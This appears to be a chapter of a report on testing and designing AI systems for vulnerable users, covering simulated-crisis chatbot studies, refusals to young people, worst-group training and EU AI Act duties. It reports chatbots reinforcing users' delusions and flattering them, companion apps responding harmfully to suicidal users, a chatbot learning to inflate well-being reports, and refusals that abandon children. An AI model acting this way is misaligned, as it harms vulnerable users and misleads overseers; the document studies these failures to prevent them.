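- to get reassurance
- to depend on the chatbot emotionally
- to play down symptoms
- to get permission or help for something risky
- to have an extreme mental state glorified

Three psychiatrists helped write the 30 combinations. The researchers ran each one three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Another model scored how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (clearly harmful).

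Scores were worst for users with psychosis or mania and best for those with OCD. But the chatbots handled OCD less well when the user wanted emotional dependence or help with a risky plan, so testing each vulnerability with only one kind of request could miss such weaknesses. Mentally healthy simulated users with the same six intents received significantly less concerning replies.

The chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as conversations went on, fastest for mania and psychosis. The researchers attribute this to a loop in which the chatbot's support worsens the user's condition. For example, a chatbot might strengthen a delusion by agreeing that a neighbour's behaviour is suspicious. The user then asks it to agree with something more extreme. Training that rewards approval may encourage such agreement.

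The researchers also tested whether one better reply could interrupt the loop. They took the first reply in a conversation to score at least 7, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next five replies improved by an average of only about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, which left most of the problem in place.

The simulated users had instructions to steer the chatbot towards a failure, so SIM-VAIL shows what can go wrong but not how often it does. The researchers also connected to the models directly, without the memory and extra safety filters that a consumer product may have. Newer versions of the tested chatbots have since come out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best, but Claude models also played the users and judged the replies. When GPT-5 took over both roles, Claude's average rose from 1.0 to 1.9. That is still low, but the researchers compared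 it with the other chatbots' scores from the original test, in which Claude models had filled both roles.

To check the judge, 27 doctors rated a sample of the exchanges. The correlation between a doctor's ratings and the judge's was 0.49, where 1 would be perfect, and the correlation between two doctors was 0.41. The judge therefore predicted a doctor's ratings about as well as a second doctor would, though neither did so very well. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers, and their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. They had trained together on the rating scheme but held different views of what a chatbot should do. A team that consults experts should record such disagreements, because an average would hide them.

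### Companion chatbots in a simulated crisis

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, with four general chatbots, testing the finished products through their public interfaces. Character.AI lets users talk to many characters, so they tried a best friend, a therapist and a bullying "cheerleader".

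A language model played six people in Singapore, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. It played each person at two stages, having suicidal thoughts and planning suicide. The researchers ran ten conversations of 20 exchanges for every combination of chatbot, person and stage, 960 in all. GPT-5.4 then flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as shaming the user, glorifying death or taking the place of professional care.

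| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Chatbots that recognised a crisis did not always respond safely. Grok recognised the danger in 85% of its conversations but still often behaved harmfully. The companion apps could sound sympathetic, but they directed users to crisis help in only 5% of conversations involving suicidal thoughts, compared with 83% for the general chatbots. When the simulated widow said she was about to end her life, Replika replied as if wishing her good night.

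Results varied widely between users. At the planning stage, the companion apps averaged about 19 flags per conversation overall, but 9 with a 26-year-old woman and 29 with the widow. The general chatbots also did worst with the widow at this stage, averaging about 8. Much of the public concern about companion apps is about teenagers, but a company that tested only with teenagers would have missed the user these products served worst. There was only one widow, though, so the results can't show whether her age, her bereavement or something else made the difference.

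The judge, GPT-5.4, is the main weakness here too. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but not the flags it assigned. Two of them disagreed with the definition of one behaviour, taking the place of professional care, which accounts for about 30% of the companion apps' flags at the planning stage. Without that behaviour, the companion apps would still average about 13 flags per conversation at that stage, compared with about 4 for the general chatbots. The researchers ran the tests between May and July 2026, and companies have updated several of the products since.

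### When refusing to answer does harm

A chatbot could avoid many flags for harmful answers by refusing to discuss anything sensitive, and many tests of child safety count a refusal as a success. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people who work with children and teenagers, including social workers, therapists, psychologists and educators, whether refusals should count as successes. Each participant read two or three invented messages from young people, with two real chatbot answers to each.

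The study paired three of its 12 messages with one refusal and one answer each. In these messages, a child wanted to leave home unnoticed with a little brother, a 12-year-old with little food at home asked how to take some from a shop, and a couple aged 14 and 16 wanted to have a baby. The practitioners warned that a refusal leaves a young person alone with the problem and can teach them that asking for help is pointless. They preferred answers that gave the young person somewhere to turn for help. One practitioner praised an answer that told the hungry child taking food is illegal and offered alternatives. Another liked an answer that told the couple what raising a baby costs.

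A chatbot can also do harm by answering a message without recognising what it implies. When a 14-year-old asked for birthday present ideas for a boyfriend who was turning 33, one chatbot only suggested presents. Practitioners preferred the answer that raised the age difference as a concern. They were also alarmed when a young person mentioned a bad grade and asked about high bridges, and a chatbot responded with a list.

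The practitioners generally favoured short, sympathetic answers that ask about the situation before giving advice and then direct the young person to someone they trust. They did not always agree on who that should be. One thought that telling a child to talk to their mother could be very dangerous, while another endorsed the same suggestion. Wording also mattered, and one practitioner warned that a girl who doesn't think of her relationship as abusive will not call a helpline with "sexual assault" in its name.

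Asking questions is risky because children may not realise how much they are revealing. One practitioner suggested that the chatbot could list the options for different ages and let the child find the right one, without asking their age.

The interviews took place in the United States in July and August 2025 and mostly covered single answers. Practitioners can misjudge what young people want, and nobody tested what a real child would do after reading each answer. The study therefore can't identify the best answer, but it does show that a test should not automatically count refusals as safe.

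### A testing procedure

A team should first write user profiles with help from professionals who have seen the relevant harm and people who have experienced it. Each profile should state the user's condition, their circumstances and what they want from the chatbot. Some profiles should differ from each other in only one trait, such as body size. The team should also include profiles of users without the vulnerability, to find out whether a failure is specific to vulnerable people.

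The team then runs conversations of at least 20 exchanges on the finished product, with its memory and filters switched on. Some simulated users should mention their condition at the start, some after several exchanges and some not at all. Missing a condition that the user never mentions shouldn't count as a failure, but the test can still show whether an earlier warning or a simple question would have protected the user. Whether a deployed chatbot should try to work out who is vulnerable is a separate design decision.

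The judge needs the user's profile and the whole conversation, and should come from a different company than the chatbot. Its instructions should not tell it to score vulnerable users lower. It should assess whether the conversation left this person better or worse off, including when the chatbot refused a request. Professionals should then grade a random sample of conversations, including some the judge rated safe, because checking only the flagged ones can't reveal what the judge missed.

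The team should report the result for the worst-served profile next to the average, but a profile can come last by chance. If a chatbot's true failure rate is 10% for every profile and the team runs ten conversations with each of 30 profiles, there is an 89% chance that at least one profile will show a failure rate of 30% or more. The team should therefore run new conversations with the worst few profiles and report the new results.

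Finally, the team has to check whether its simulated users behave like real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who used AI agents for practical tasks. The simulated users gave more positive feedback than the real ones, and more capable models were not necessarily more realistic. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimated agents' success rates on the hardest tasks and overestimated them on moderately difficult ones. Neither study involved people in distress, for whom the mismatch could be larger or smaller.

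The doctors who checked SIM-VAIL found most simulated messages plausible, but a simulated user can sound like a patient and still react to bad advice differently than a patient would. A team can't ethically ask people in crisis to try an untested chatbot, but it can compare its simulations with conversations that real users have agreed to share. It can also ask people who have recovered from a similar crisis where the simulated user stops behaving as they would have.

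## Changing the design to prevent harm

If a test shows that a companion chatbot responds badly to a grieving widow, the team has to decide what to change. The main options are to drop the system, change the goal it optimises, collect better data, train for the group it serves worst, limit what it may do, or hand hard cases to a person. The team should consider them in roughly that order, because collecting data for a system that should not exist wastes effort, and training a model harder towards the wrong goal makes the model worse. Limits and human review come last because they reduce the harm from a fault without removing it, though most systems will need them anyway.

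### Not building the system

*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes non-development, which is deciding not to build a proposed system, from abandonment, which is deciding to stop building or using one. Either can be right when the task itself is the problem. *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (Hundt, Schuller and Kacianka, 2024) gives the example of an experiment in which a robot assigned labels such as "criminal" and "doctor" to people based on their appearance. The robot's choices showed racial and gender bias, but the task would have been unsound even without that bias, because a face doesn't show whether someone has committed a crime.

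Other systems are legitimate but don't help. Hundt and colleagues also describe Wright's research on care robots for older people in Japan, which found that the robots gave staff more work because they had to be set up, moved, cleaned and supervised. Residents followed a robot's exercise routine only if a staff member stood there copying it. Before the robot arrived, staff had led the exercises themselves.

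Abandoning a system, or never building it, can also harm people. If a city bans driverless cars, human drivers will go on injuring pedestrians, and if a company withdraws a companion chatbot, some isolated people will lose a source of support. Chappidi and Singh therefore treat abandonment as good or bad depending on the case. To be fair, a system should be compared with whatever people will use instead, which in Amsterdam was a group of caseworkers with biases of their own.

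Teams often drop projects for reasons other than ethics. Chappidi and Singh reviewed the literature, a database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners, and sorted the reasons for dropping systems into six categories: ethical concerns, stakeholder feedback, technical difficulties during development, organisational changes, lack of resources, and legal worries. Someone who wants to stop a harmful project may therefore get further by showing that the team cannot measure what it wants to predict, or that nobody has budgeted for maintenance. But a harmful system that is cheap, legal and popular won't face any of these obstacles.

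### Changing the goal

If a chatbot exploits lonely people because its developers reward it for time spent talking, the direct remedy is to reward something else. Adding safety examples to the training data failed in the experiments on targeted manipulation, which kept the reward for pleasing users.

Developers often try to keep the old goal and subtract a penalty for harm. This works only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose one reply keeps a lonely user talking for 30 minutes and has a 2% chance of contributing to serious harm. Another encourages the user to call a friend, keeps them for 25 minutes and has a 0.1% chance of harm. With a penalty of k minutes per harm, the replies score

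30 − 0.02k and 25 − 0.001k.

The safer reply scores higher only if k, the penalty for harm in minutes, is above about 263, so a penalty of 100 minutes may sound severe but doesn't change which reply is chosen. A team that doesn't want to measure harm in minutes can rule out replies above a certain risk and choose among the rest, though it then has to estimate the risk well.

A better goal can also be gamed. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues point out that if software scored children's expressions in family videos, parents might coach their children to smile more. Similarly, a company that trains a chatbot on users' reports of well-being should expect the chatbot to learn ways to improve the reports without improving well-being. The company should check the reports against evidence the chatbot can't easily influence, such as interviews with a sample of users months later. These checks would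 slow feedback and probably reduce revenue.

### Collecting better data

Adding data helps most when a group is nearly absent from the dataset. Random error in an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so adding 150 people to a group of 50 halves the error, while adding them to a group of 10,000 reduces it by less than 1%. But the new examples have to include the situations the model gets wrong. The models that misjudged the woman in the backwards-moving wheelchair became more confident in their mistake after training on typical wheelchair users.

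Collecting data also exposes people, and a team can reduce that exposure by recording less. When Martinez Pandiani's team considered how to count the children in family videos, it chose to detect whether a frame contained any child, without identifying the child, because it could not justify building an archive of children's faces. It planned to run the software on its own servers, delete the videos afterwards and publish only totals for unnamed channels.

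Those totals would be less useful as evidence because they could not show, for instance, that one sibling worked far more than another. After designing the dataset and the measurements, the team paused to consider the ethical problems before running the analysis. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues hold that some research should not use intrusive technology at all, whatever the safeguards.

### Training for the worst-served group

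Even with enough data, ordinary training can neglect a small group because it minimises the average error. Worst-group training minimises the largest group error instead:

minimise over θ the maximum over g of L_g(θ).

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable settings, and L_g(θ) is the model's average loss, a measure of error, on group g. In practice, the training program gives each group a weight, raises the weight of groups with high losses, and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted total loss.

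Suppose a team has three candidate models for a voice-controlled system, and 5% of its users have impaired speech.

| Model | Error, other users | Error, impaired speech | Average error | Largest group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 40% | 5.8% | 40% |
| B | 6% | 15% | 6.5% | 15% |
| C | 14% | 14% | 14.0% | 14% |

Minimising average error selects A, which fails people with impaired speech two times in five. If A and B were the only options, worst-group training would select B, greatly reducing error for the 5% of users with impaired speech and raising it by two points for everyone else. But when C is available, worst-group training selects C, which has an error one point lower than B's for the 5% but more than double B's for the other 95%. This is close to levelling down. A guaranteed minimum standard for every group avoids this. If no group's error may exceed 20%, B is selected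 because it has the lowest average error among the models that qualify.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) made worst-group training well known. In one test, a model identified hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. An ordinary model was right 94.8% of the time on average but only 41.1% of the time for its worst group, and worst-group training at first made no difference. The network was large enough to memorise every training picture, so its training error was close to zero in all groups and the method had little error to reduce.

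Stopping the training early, before the network had memorised the pictures, solved this. Accuracy for the worst group rose to 88.3%, and average accuracy fell to 91.8%. The paper compares the 88.3% with 25.0% for an ordinary model that also stopped early, but the fully trained model's 41.1% is the fairer baseline. Against that baseline, accuracy for the worst group rose by 47 points and average accuracy fell by three, which is still impressive.

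More recent results are less favorable. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that the method still helps minority groups but trains slowly, usually produces smaller gains than two newer techniques, and reduced accuracy for the majority on one dataset.

The method also needs to know which group each training example belongs to. Errors in those labels can undo much of the benefit of fairness methods that rely on them. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) compresses training data in a way meant to treat groups evenly. On one image dataset, the gap in error rates between groups rose from about 16% with correct labels to 38% at a label-noise level of 50%. The team also has to choose the right groups to label. If it labels "wheelchair users", a model can do well for that group overall while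 still failing the few who travel backwards.

### Language models and small groups' preferences

Developers have adapted the idea to language models, which they commonly train on people's choices between pairs of answers. A 2024 method called MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's preferences separately, then trains the model to satisfy the least satisfied group. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) does something similar without a separate model of each group's preferences.

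*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF works badly for the groups that need it most. In the paper's test, a minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's. With less than that, the method relied on preferences estimated from very few answers. The paper's alternative learns what the groups have in common from everyone's data, and uses each group's own data only for what sets it apart. In a film-review task where the minority supplied 1% of the data, the alternative raised the minority's average score from 0.590 to 0.687. Perfect knowledge of the minority's preferences would have given 0.808.

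On mathematics problems, the new method performed better than the older one when the minority supplied 1% to 10% of the data, but worse at 15% and 20%. This suggests that borrowing from the majority helps a group with little data but can lead to worse results for a group that has enough. The groups in these tests were simulated and the models were small.

Training a model to satisfy only the least satisfied group also wastes what it could learn from the others. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) gives every group some weight and increases it for groups that have scored poorly so far. If one group has averaged 0.7 and another 0.8, the first gets about 2.7 times the weight of the second. Compared with plain averaging, this improved the worst group's score by up to 28%. It also usually gave a higher average score than training on the worst group alone, though not for the smallest model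 on one task. Raw survey answers stay with each group, which helps privacy. But the preferences in this experiment were another model's predictions of how groups would answer surveys, so the scores are only as reliable as those predictions.

All these methods look for one model that is acceptable to everyone. If half of users want a brief answer and half want a detailed one, any single answer disappoints somebody. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) lets the answer depend on the user's groups. It measures distortion, which is the benefit a group would get from the best fixed choice for that group, divided by the benefit it actually gets. On people's ratings of four coffees, tailoring the choice to groups reduced the worst group's distortion from 1.28 to 1.08. The best fixed choice would have given that group 28% more benefit than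 a shared compromise did, but only 8% more than the tailored version. The system has to know each user's groups both in training and in use, which is harmless in a coffee study but much riskier when the groups are based on disability or mental illness.

Claims of improvement for the worst-served group need careful reading. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) tested different prompts, or written instructions, for language models that classify text. In one test, the best of 36 prompts raised the worst group's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. If none of the prompts had been better than the original, the best would still have shown an average gain of 2.7 points by chance. In another test, a prompt raised accuracy in Amharic, the worst-served language, by 6.1 points, but the lowest accuracy for any language rose by only 2.4 points because German then became the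 lowest. None of the four significant gains on the main model held up on two other models. A team should report both the new minimum and the change for the group that was worst off at the start, and repeat the test when it switches models.

These methods serve a group's preferences, which may not protect vulnerable people from harm. A chatbot that tells people dependent on its approval what they want to hear may satisfy their preferences perfectly while exploiting them. Worst-group training can correct neglect, but it doesn't address exploitation unless the team measures harm as well as users' approval.

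### Limiting what the system may do

Limits on how a vehicle or robot moves can protect people whom the designers never thought of. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a car at 10 miles per hour needs about a third of the distance it needs at 17. Slowing down past parked cars near a school protects a running child and a wheelchair user moving backwards, whether or not the software predicts their movements correctly. Designers could likewise bar a delivery robot from entering a crossing until it has room to leave without blocking the ramp.

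Such limits should not depend on the model's level of confidence. A rule to slow down when confidence is low would not have saved Treviranus's friend, because the models' confidence was high.

A limit disadvantages everyone who would have been safe without it, and with chatbots the disadvantage can be serious. Xu and colleagues argue that refusing sensitive topics or removing all warmth takes support away from people who benefit from it, and may drive them to less regulated products. They give no estimate of how many would switch. They also doubt that restrictions on wording achieve much, since warm and cool chatbots can both foster dependence if people can use them without limit. They would still forbid endearments and claims of a unique bond, and have the chatbot keep a calm tone and steer people towards human company. These restrictions take little away from anyone, though companies that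 sell companionship will disagree.

### Handing hard cases to a person

A human reviewer can notice something the system has no category for, but only if the case reaches them. Systems usually refer low-confidence cases to reviewers, so reviewers don't see the mistakes made with high confidence. The team should therefore also send them a random sample of high-confidence cases.

The reviewer also has to be willing to disagree with the system. In an experiment described by the European Commission (2025), 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override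 the advice. Reviewers probably need that guidance, explicit authority to reject the system's advice, and information the system didn't have. Asking them to record a judgement before they see the recommendation may also help.

Staffing is the other weak point. Suppose one remote operator looks after 50 delivery robots, and each independently needs help 2% of the time. Two or more will need help at once about 26% of the time, and a wheelchair user blocked by one of them will have to wait. On a snowy day, when many robots get stuck at the same time, the wait will be much longer.

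### Protecting everyone or only people at risk

Safeguards can be universal, applying to every user, or targeted, applying only to users judged vulnerable. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, 2% of whom are vulnerable to a particular harm. A detector finds 90% of the vulnerable users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
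| Not vulnerable | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 27% of the people the detector flags are vulnerable, even though it sounds accurate. For that share to reach half, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 1.8% of people who aren't vulnerable, down from 5%, without missing any more vulnerable people. If a person spent ten minutes checking each flag, the checks would take about 11,000 hours, or a year's work for six or seven people.

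Which safeguard is better depends on what it costs the people who don't need it. Let b be the benefit to each vulnerable person it covers, c the burden on each other person it covers, and s the cost to each user of being screened, including the loss of privacy. The universal version does better than the targeted one by

2,000b − 931,000c + 1,000,000s.

If screening is no burden to users, the universal safeguard is better only when b is more than about 466 times c. That may be true of a rule against the chatbot claiming to be the only one who understands the user, because the rule would disadvantage hardly anyone. It is less likely to be true of a ban on discussing diets. But if people mind the screening almost as much as the safeguard itself (s above 0.93c), the universal version is better however small b is. Companies tend to leave s out of the calculation. The calculation also counts everyone's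 gains and losses equally, so a team that gives priority to people who are worse off should increase b.

Designers can target a safeguard without detecting who is at risk by letting people choose it. Someone recovering from anorexia could switch off calorie figures in a health app without telling anybody why. This avoids wrongly flagging people and prevents most of the loss of privacy. But it misses people who don't know they are at risk or don't want protection, so it works best when the default settings already provide decent protection.

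### The dispute over identifying vulnerable people

The case for identifying vulnerable people is that a default that is safe for most users can be dangerous for a few. Chatbots gave safer answers about dieting when they knew that the user had an eating disorder. A universal rule could have matched that only by withholding ordinary advice from everyone else. A team also can't test whether its system fails a group, or train the system for that group, without knowing who belongs to it. Refusing to collect this information can look respectful but leave the people concerned no better protected. Even Xu and colleagues, who distrust labels, would take a child's age into account.

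The argument against collecting information about users' vulnerabilities is that the information can itself cause harm. A list of users with dementia could help a fraudster find victims. European data protection law prohibits processing health data, with exceptions, partly because such data makes people easier to abuse. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues call the general problem a "protection paradox", because protecting people from exposure may require exposing them again. They also warn of "narrative fixing", in which a label such as "exploited child" stays attached to someone who may come to see their life differently.

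Protection can also be paternalistic, overriding people's choices for their own good. An adult with a psychiatric diagnosis may enjoy a companion chatbot and come to no harm from it. Barring her because of the diagnosis restricts and insults her, and she may then hide it from a service that needs to know. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that a chatbot should not treat every conversation with a chronically ill person as an emergency. Still, a person's choice is a weaker reason not to intervene when the product has shaped that choice, for example by adapting over months to be easier company than other people.

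Xu and colleagues propose four safeguards to try to settle the dispute. The system should infer only what it needs for its reply, so it can decline to confirm a user's belief that the neighbours are plotting without concluding that the user has psychosis. It should let its assessment expire instead of storing a label. Users should be able to contest the assessment, and any intervention should be proportionate to the danger and preferably reversible.

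These are good rules, but they conflict with another part of the article. Xu and colleagues say that dependence develops gradually and shows only across many conversations, and a system that doesn't keep its assessments will have trouble detecting it. One compromise is to record hours of use but no conclusions about the user's mind, and to let the user see and delete the record. Contesting an assessment is also difficult when the danger is a delusion, because the user will sincerely disagree with it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that current systems cannot reliably recognise these situations and respond as the framework requires.

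For now, the burden of proof should probably fall on whoever wants to identify vulnerable people. A team should begin with universal safeguards that barely inconvenience other users, add settings that people can choose, and let the system respond to what users say about themselves without storing it as a label. Detecting vulnerability without people's knowledge is hard to justify unless the harm is severe, no milder measure would prevent it, and a wrongly flagged person loses little. By this standard, a chatbot would be justified in offering a crisis line to someone who turns out to be fine, but not in locking their account.

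### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause of harm | Remedies that address it | What is unlikely to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The task is illegitimate, or the system helps nobody | Not building it | More accurate predictions |
| The system gains from people's weaknesses | Changing the goal; limits on what it may do | Safety examples added to the training data |
| A group is missing from the data | Collecting data with the group's consent; learning what it shares with other groups | Extra weight on a handful of examples |
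| The average hides a small group | Worst-group training; a maximum error for every group | More data in the same proportions |
| The model is confident and wrong about unusual people | Limits that don't depend on its confidence; data that includes unusual behaviour | Handing over only uncertain cases |
| Past decisions were biased | New labels; a different goal; not building it | Reweighting alone, as in Amsterdam; a reviewer who follows the system's advice |
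| Groups want different things | Settings that people choose; answers tailored to groups, where membership is not sensitive | One compromise for everyone |
| Safe advice depends on the user's circumstances | Universal safeguards; questions before advice; use of what people volunteer | A fixed list of vulnerable groups |
| Nobody can step in when the system gets stuck | A person with the time and authority to act | An operator responsible for too many machines |

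## Monitoring, appeals and legal responsibility after release

A system that passed its tests can still harm people once it is in use. The people it affects may differ from those in the tests, and a software update may undo a working safeguard. The team therefore has to keep measuring harm after release, give people a way to get wrong decisions changed, and decide in advance what would lead it to switch the system off. The law can push organisations to do this, but many of the relevant rules are new, postponed or disputed.

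### What to watch

The team should keep checking that the system meets the minimum standard promised to each group, because an average can improve when a system drives people away. Suppose a voice-controlled system has 1,000 users, 50 of whom have impaired speech. It makes errors on 40% of those users' commands and 4% of everyone else's, so the average error rate is 5.8%. If 40 of the 50 users with impaired speech stop using the system, the average falls to 4.4%, and a manager who sees only the average will think the system has improved.

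The number of users in each group matters as much as the results. A fall may mean that people are leaving, and a rise may mean that the system now has users it was not tested for, as when a chatbot built for office workers becomes popular in schools. Either change is a reason to repeat the original tests. For a companion chatbot, the team should also examine the heaviest users separately, because average use barely reflects dependence on the product.

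People who give up before a decision are the hardest for monitoring to detect. Suppose a welfare system approves 90% of completed claims from each of two groups, but 15% of people in one group abandon the form and 45% in the other do. Out of every 1,000 people in each group who start a claim, 765 in the first and 495 in the second receive money, despite identical approval rates. The agency should count how many people drop out at each step, then telephone a random sample of them to find out why, because some will have found a job while others will have failed to upload a photograph of their passport.

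### Why complaints mislead

Most organisations learn about harm from complaints, but groups differ in how often they complain.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 200 (2%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Share of harmed people who complain | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 |
| Complaints | 20 | 20 |

The complaint rates are equal, although people in group B are five times as likely to be harmed. To estimate harm from complaints, the team has to divide the number of complaints by the share of harmed people who complain, which it usually doesn't know.

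Some people never complain because they don't know that software affected them. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, lists tools that the British immigration system uses or is trying out, including software that estimates the age of asylum seekers and a tool that marks possible sham marriages with a red or green light. Chiusi found that officials routinely cite national security when they refuse requests for information about such tools. Even an asylum seeker who learns about the software may not want to annoy the department that decides whether she can stay. Others don't complain because they don't recognise the harm, like the chatbot users who thanked Claude for confirming their delusions.

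The most direct remedy is to review cases at random, whether or not anyone complained. Reviewing 400 cases from each group would find about 8 harmed people in group A and 40 in group B, a difference far too large to be due to chance. This method works well for wrongly rejected claims, because a reviewer can find the mistake in the file, but it is poor at detecting that a chatbot has slowly replaced someone's friends. To find that kind of harm, the team has to contact people and ask.

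Outreach also makes people more likely to report harm. If a campaign in several languages doubles the reporting rate in group B, complaints there rise from 20 to 40 even though the system harms no more people than before. A manager with a target for reducing complaints could then meet it more easily by cancelling the campaign. The team should therefore judge the system by the random reviews and treat a rise in complaints after outreach as a sign that the outreach worked.

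Advocacy groups can report on behalf of people who are afraid to give their names. A welfare adviser may notice the same fault in six clients' cases when each client thinks it happened only to them. Advisers' clients are not a random sample, so these reports are better for discovering a fault than for estimating how common it is. Outside auditors can find problems the team never thought to check for, as journalists did when they looked at how Amsterdam's model treated parents. An auditor needs to be free to choose the cases and publish the results without the organisation's permission, because otherwise the organisation can steer the audit towards the groups it already serves well.

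### What appeals reveal

Appeal figures are easy to misread. Suppose a system rejects 1,000 claims from each of two groups. In the first group, 300 people appeal and 60 win. In the second, 40 appeal and 20 win. The system looks worse for the first group if we count successful appeals (60 against 20), but worse for the second if we compare success rates (20% against 50%).

Neither figure includes wrongful rejections that nobody appealed. If a random review finds that 10% of the remaining rejections were wrong, that adds 70 people in the first group and 96 in the second. The system then wrongly rejected 130 people in the first group and 116 in the second, so its error rates were fairly similar. But only 17% of the wrongly rejected people in the second group got the mistake corrected, compared with 46% in the first.

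An agency can narrow that gap by treating each successful appeal as a report of a fault. If one claimant wins because the software counted a student loan as income, the agency should find everyone else with a student loan and correct their claims without waiting for them to appeal. It should also keep paying existing claimants until it decides their appeals, because someone who loses their flat in the meantime gains little from winning. Appeals are still a weak main safeguard because they come after the harm, and in the British survey a promised right of appeal did little to make claimants more willing to accept an automated decision.

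### Deciding in advance when to stop

After launch, an organisation has staff, contracts and reputations that depend on the system, so almost any bad result can seem like a reason to adjust it again rather than stop. Amsterdam stopped its welfare pilot, but that decision depended on one official's judgement. A written stopping rule specifies what the team measures, how often they check it, what limit applies, and who must act if the limit is crossed.

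The error limit that triggers a stop has to allow for chance. Suppose an agency promises that no more than 5% of rejections will be wrong in any of five groups, and reviews 100 random rejections from each group every month, which makes 60 checks a year. If the true error rate is exactly 5% in every group and the agency stops the system whenever a check finds 10 or more wrongful rejections, there is an 82% chance of at least one needless stop during the year. Raising the limit to 12 reduces this to about 23%. The higher limit still catches serious trouble quickly. If the error rate in one group rises to 15%, there is an 84% chance that the system will be stopped in the first month and a 97% chance that it will be stopped within two.

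A rule like this is unsuitable for deaths or serious injuries, where waiting for a statistically convincing number of cases would be unacceptable. One death or serious injury that the system plausibly caused should be enough to pause the affected function during an investigation. Near misses deserve the same attention when only luck prevented an injury.

The rule for switching off a system must also specify what will replace it. If a welfare agency switches off its software when no caseworkers are available, claimants will still face delays. The team could stop accepting new users first, or turn off only the function that caused the harm.

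Voluntary rules are weak when money is at stake. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report on advanced AI by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop among the gaps in UK regulation.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or sell it under their name, from deployers, the organisations that use it. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act, mostly to give companies more time to comply. Four provisions matter most for vulnerable people.

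| Provision | Position after the July 2026 amendment |
|---|---|
| Ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, Article 5(1)(b) | Unchanged and already in force |
| Considering minors and other vulnerable groups, Article 9 | Wording unchanged; postponed |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment, Article 27 | May refer to a data protection assessment; postponed |
| Using sensitive data to detect bias, Article 4a | Extended to many more organisations; already in force |

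The postponed duties take effect on December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and welfare decisions, and on August 2, 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

#### The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting a person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's guide, explains that the word "effect" means nobody has to have intended the distortion. A chatbot that learned from user ratings to encourage people's addictions could therefore break this ban even if its developers never intended it to. The neighbouring ban on manipulation is narrower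 in one respect, because it covers only "subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur summarises it in *Prohibited practices*.

Whether the law would apply depends on the user. Gullibility is not a listed vulnerability, but addiction might count as a disability, and a court might accept severe isolation as a "specific social situation". The harm must also be significant, which could exclude an insurer that overcharges each bereaved customer by £40 a year. A regulator would also have to show that the system made use of the vulnerability, which requires results broken down by group, and companies rarely collect these.

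So far the ban has had little visible effect. It has applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025. About a year after it took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced enforcing any of the Act's bans, and that responsibility for them was divided among many national bodies. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the amendment did not suspend or delay the existing bans.

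The amendment added bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and their wording handles unintended harm more clearly. A provider breaks them if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and it has no reasonable safeguards to prevent it. A deployer breaks them only by using the system for that purpose. If the same test applied to exploitation, a developer's responsibility would depend on whether it could have foreseen that lonely users would become dependent and what it did about it. Developers could prepare for that test more easily than for a ban on an "effect".

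#### Assessing the risk to vulnerable groups

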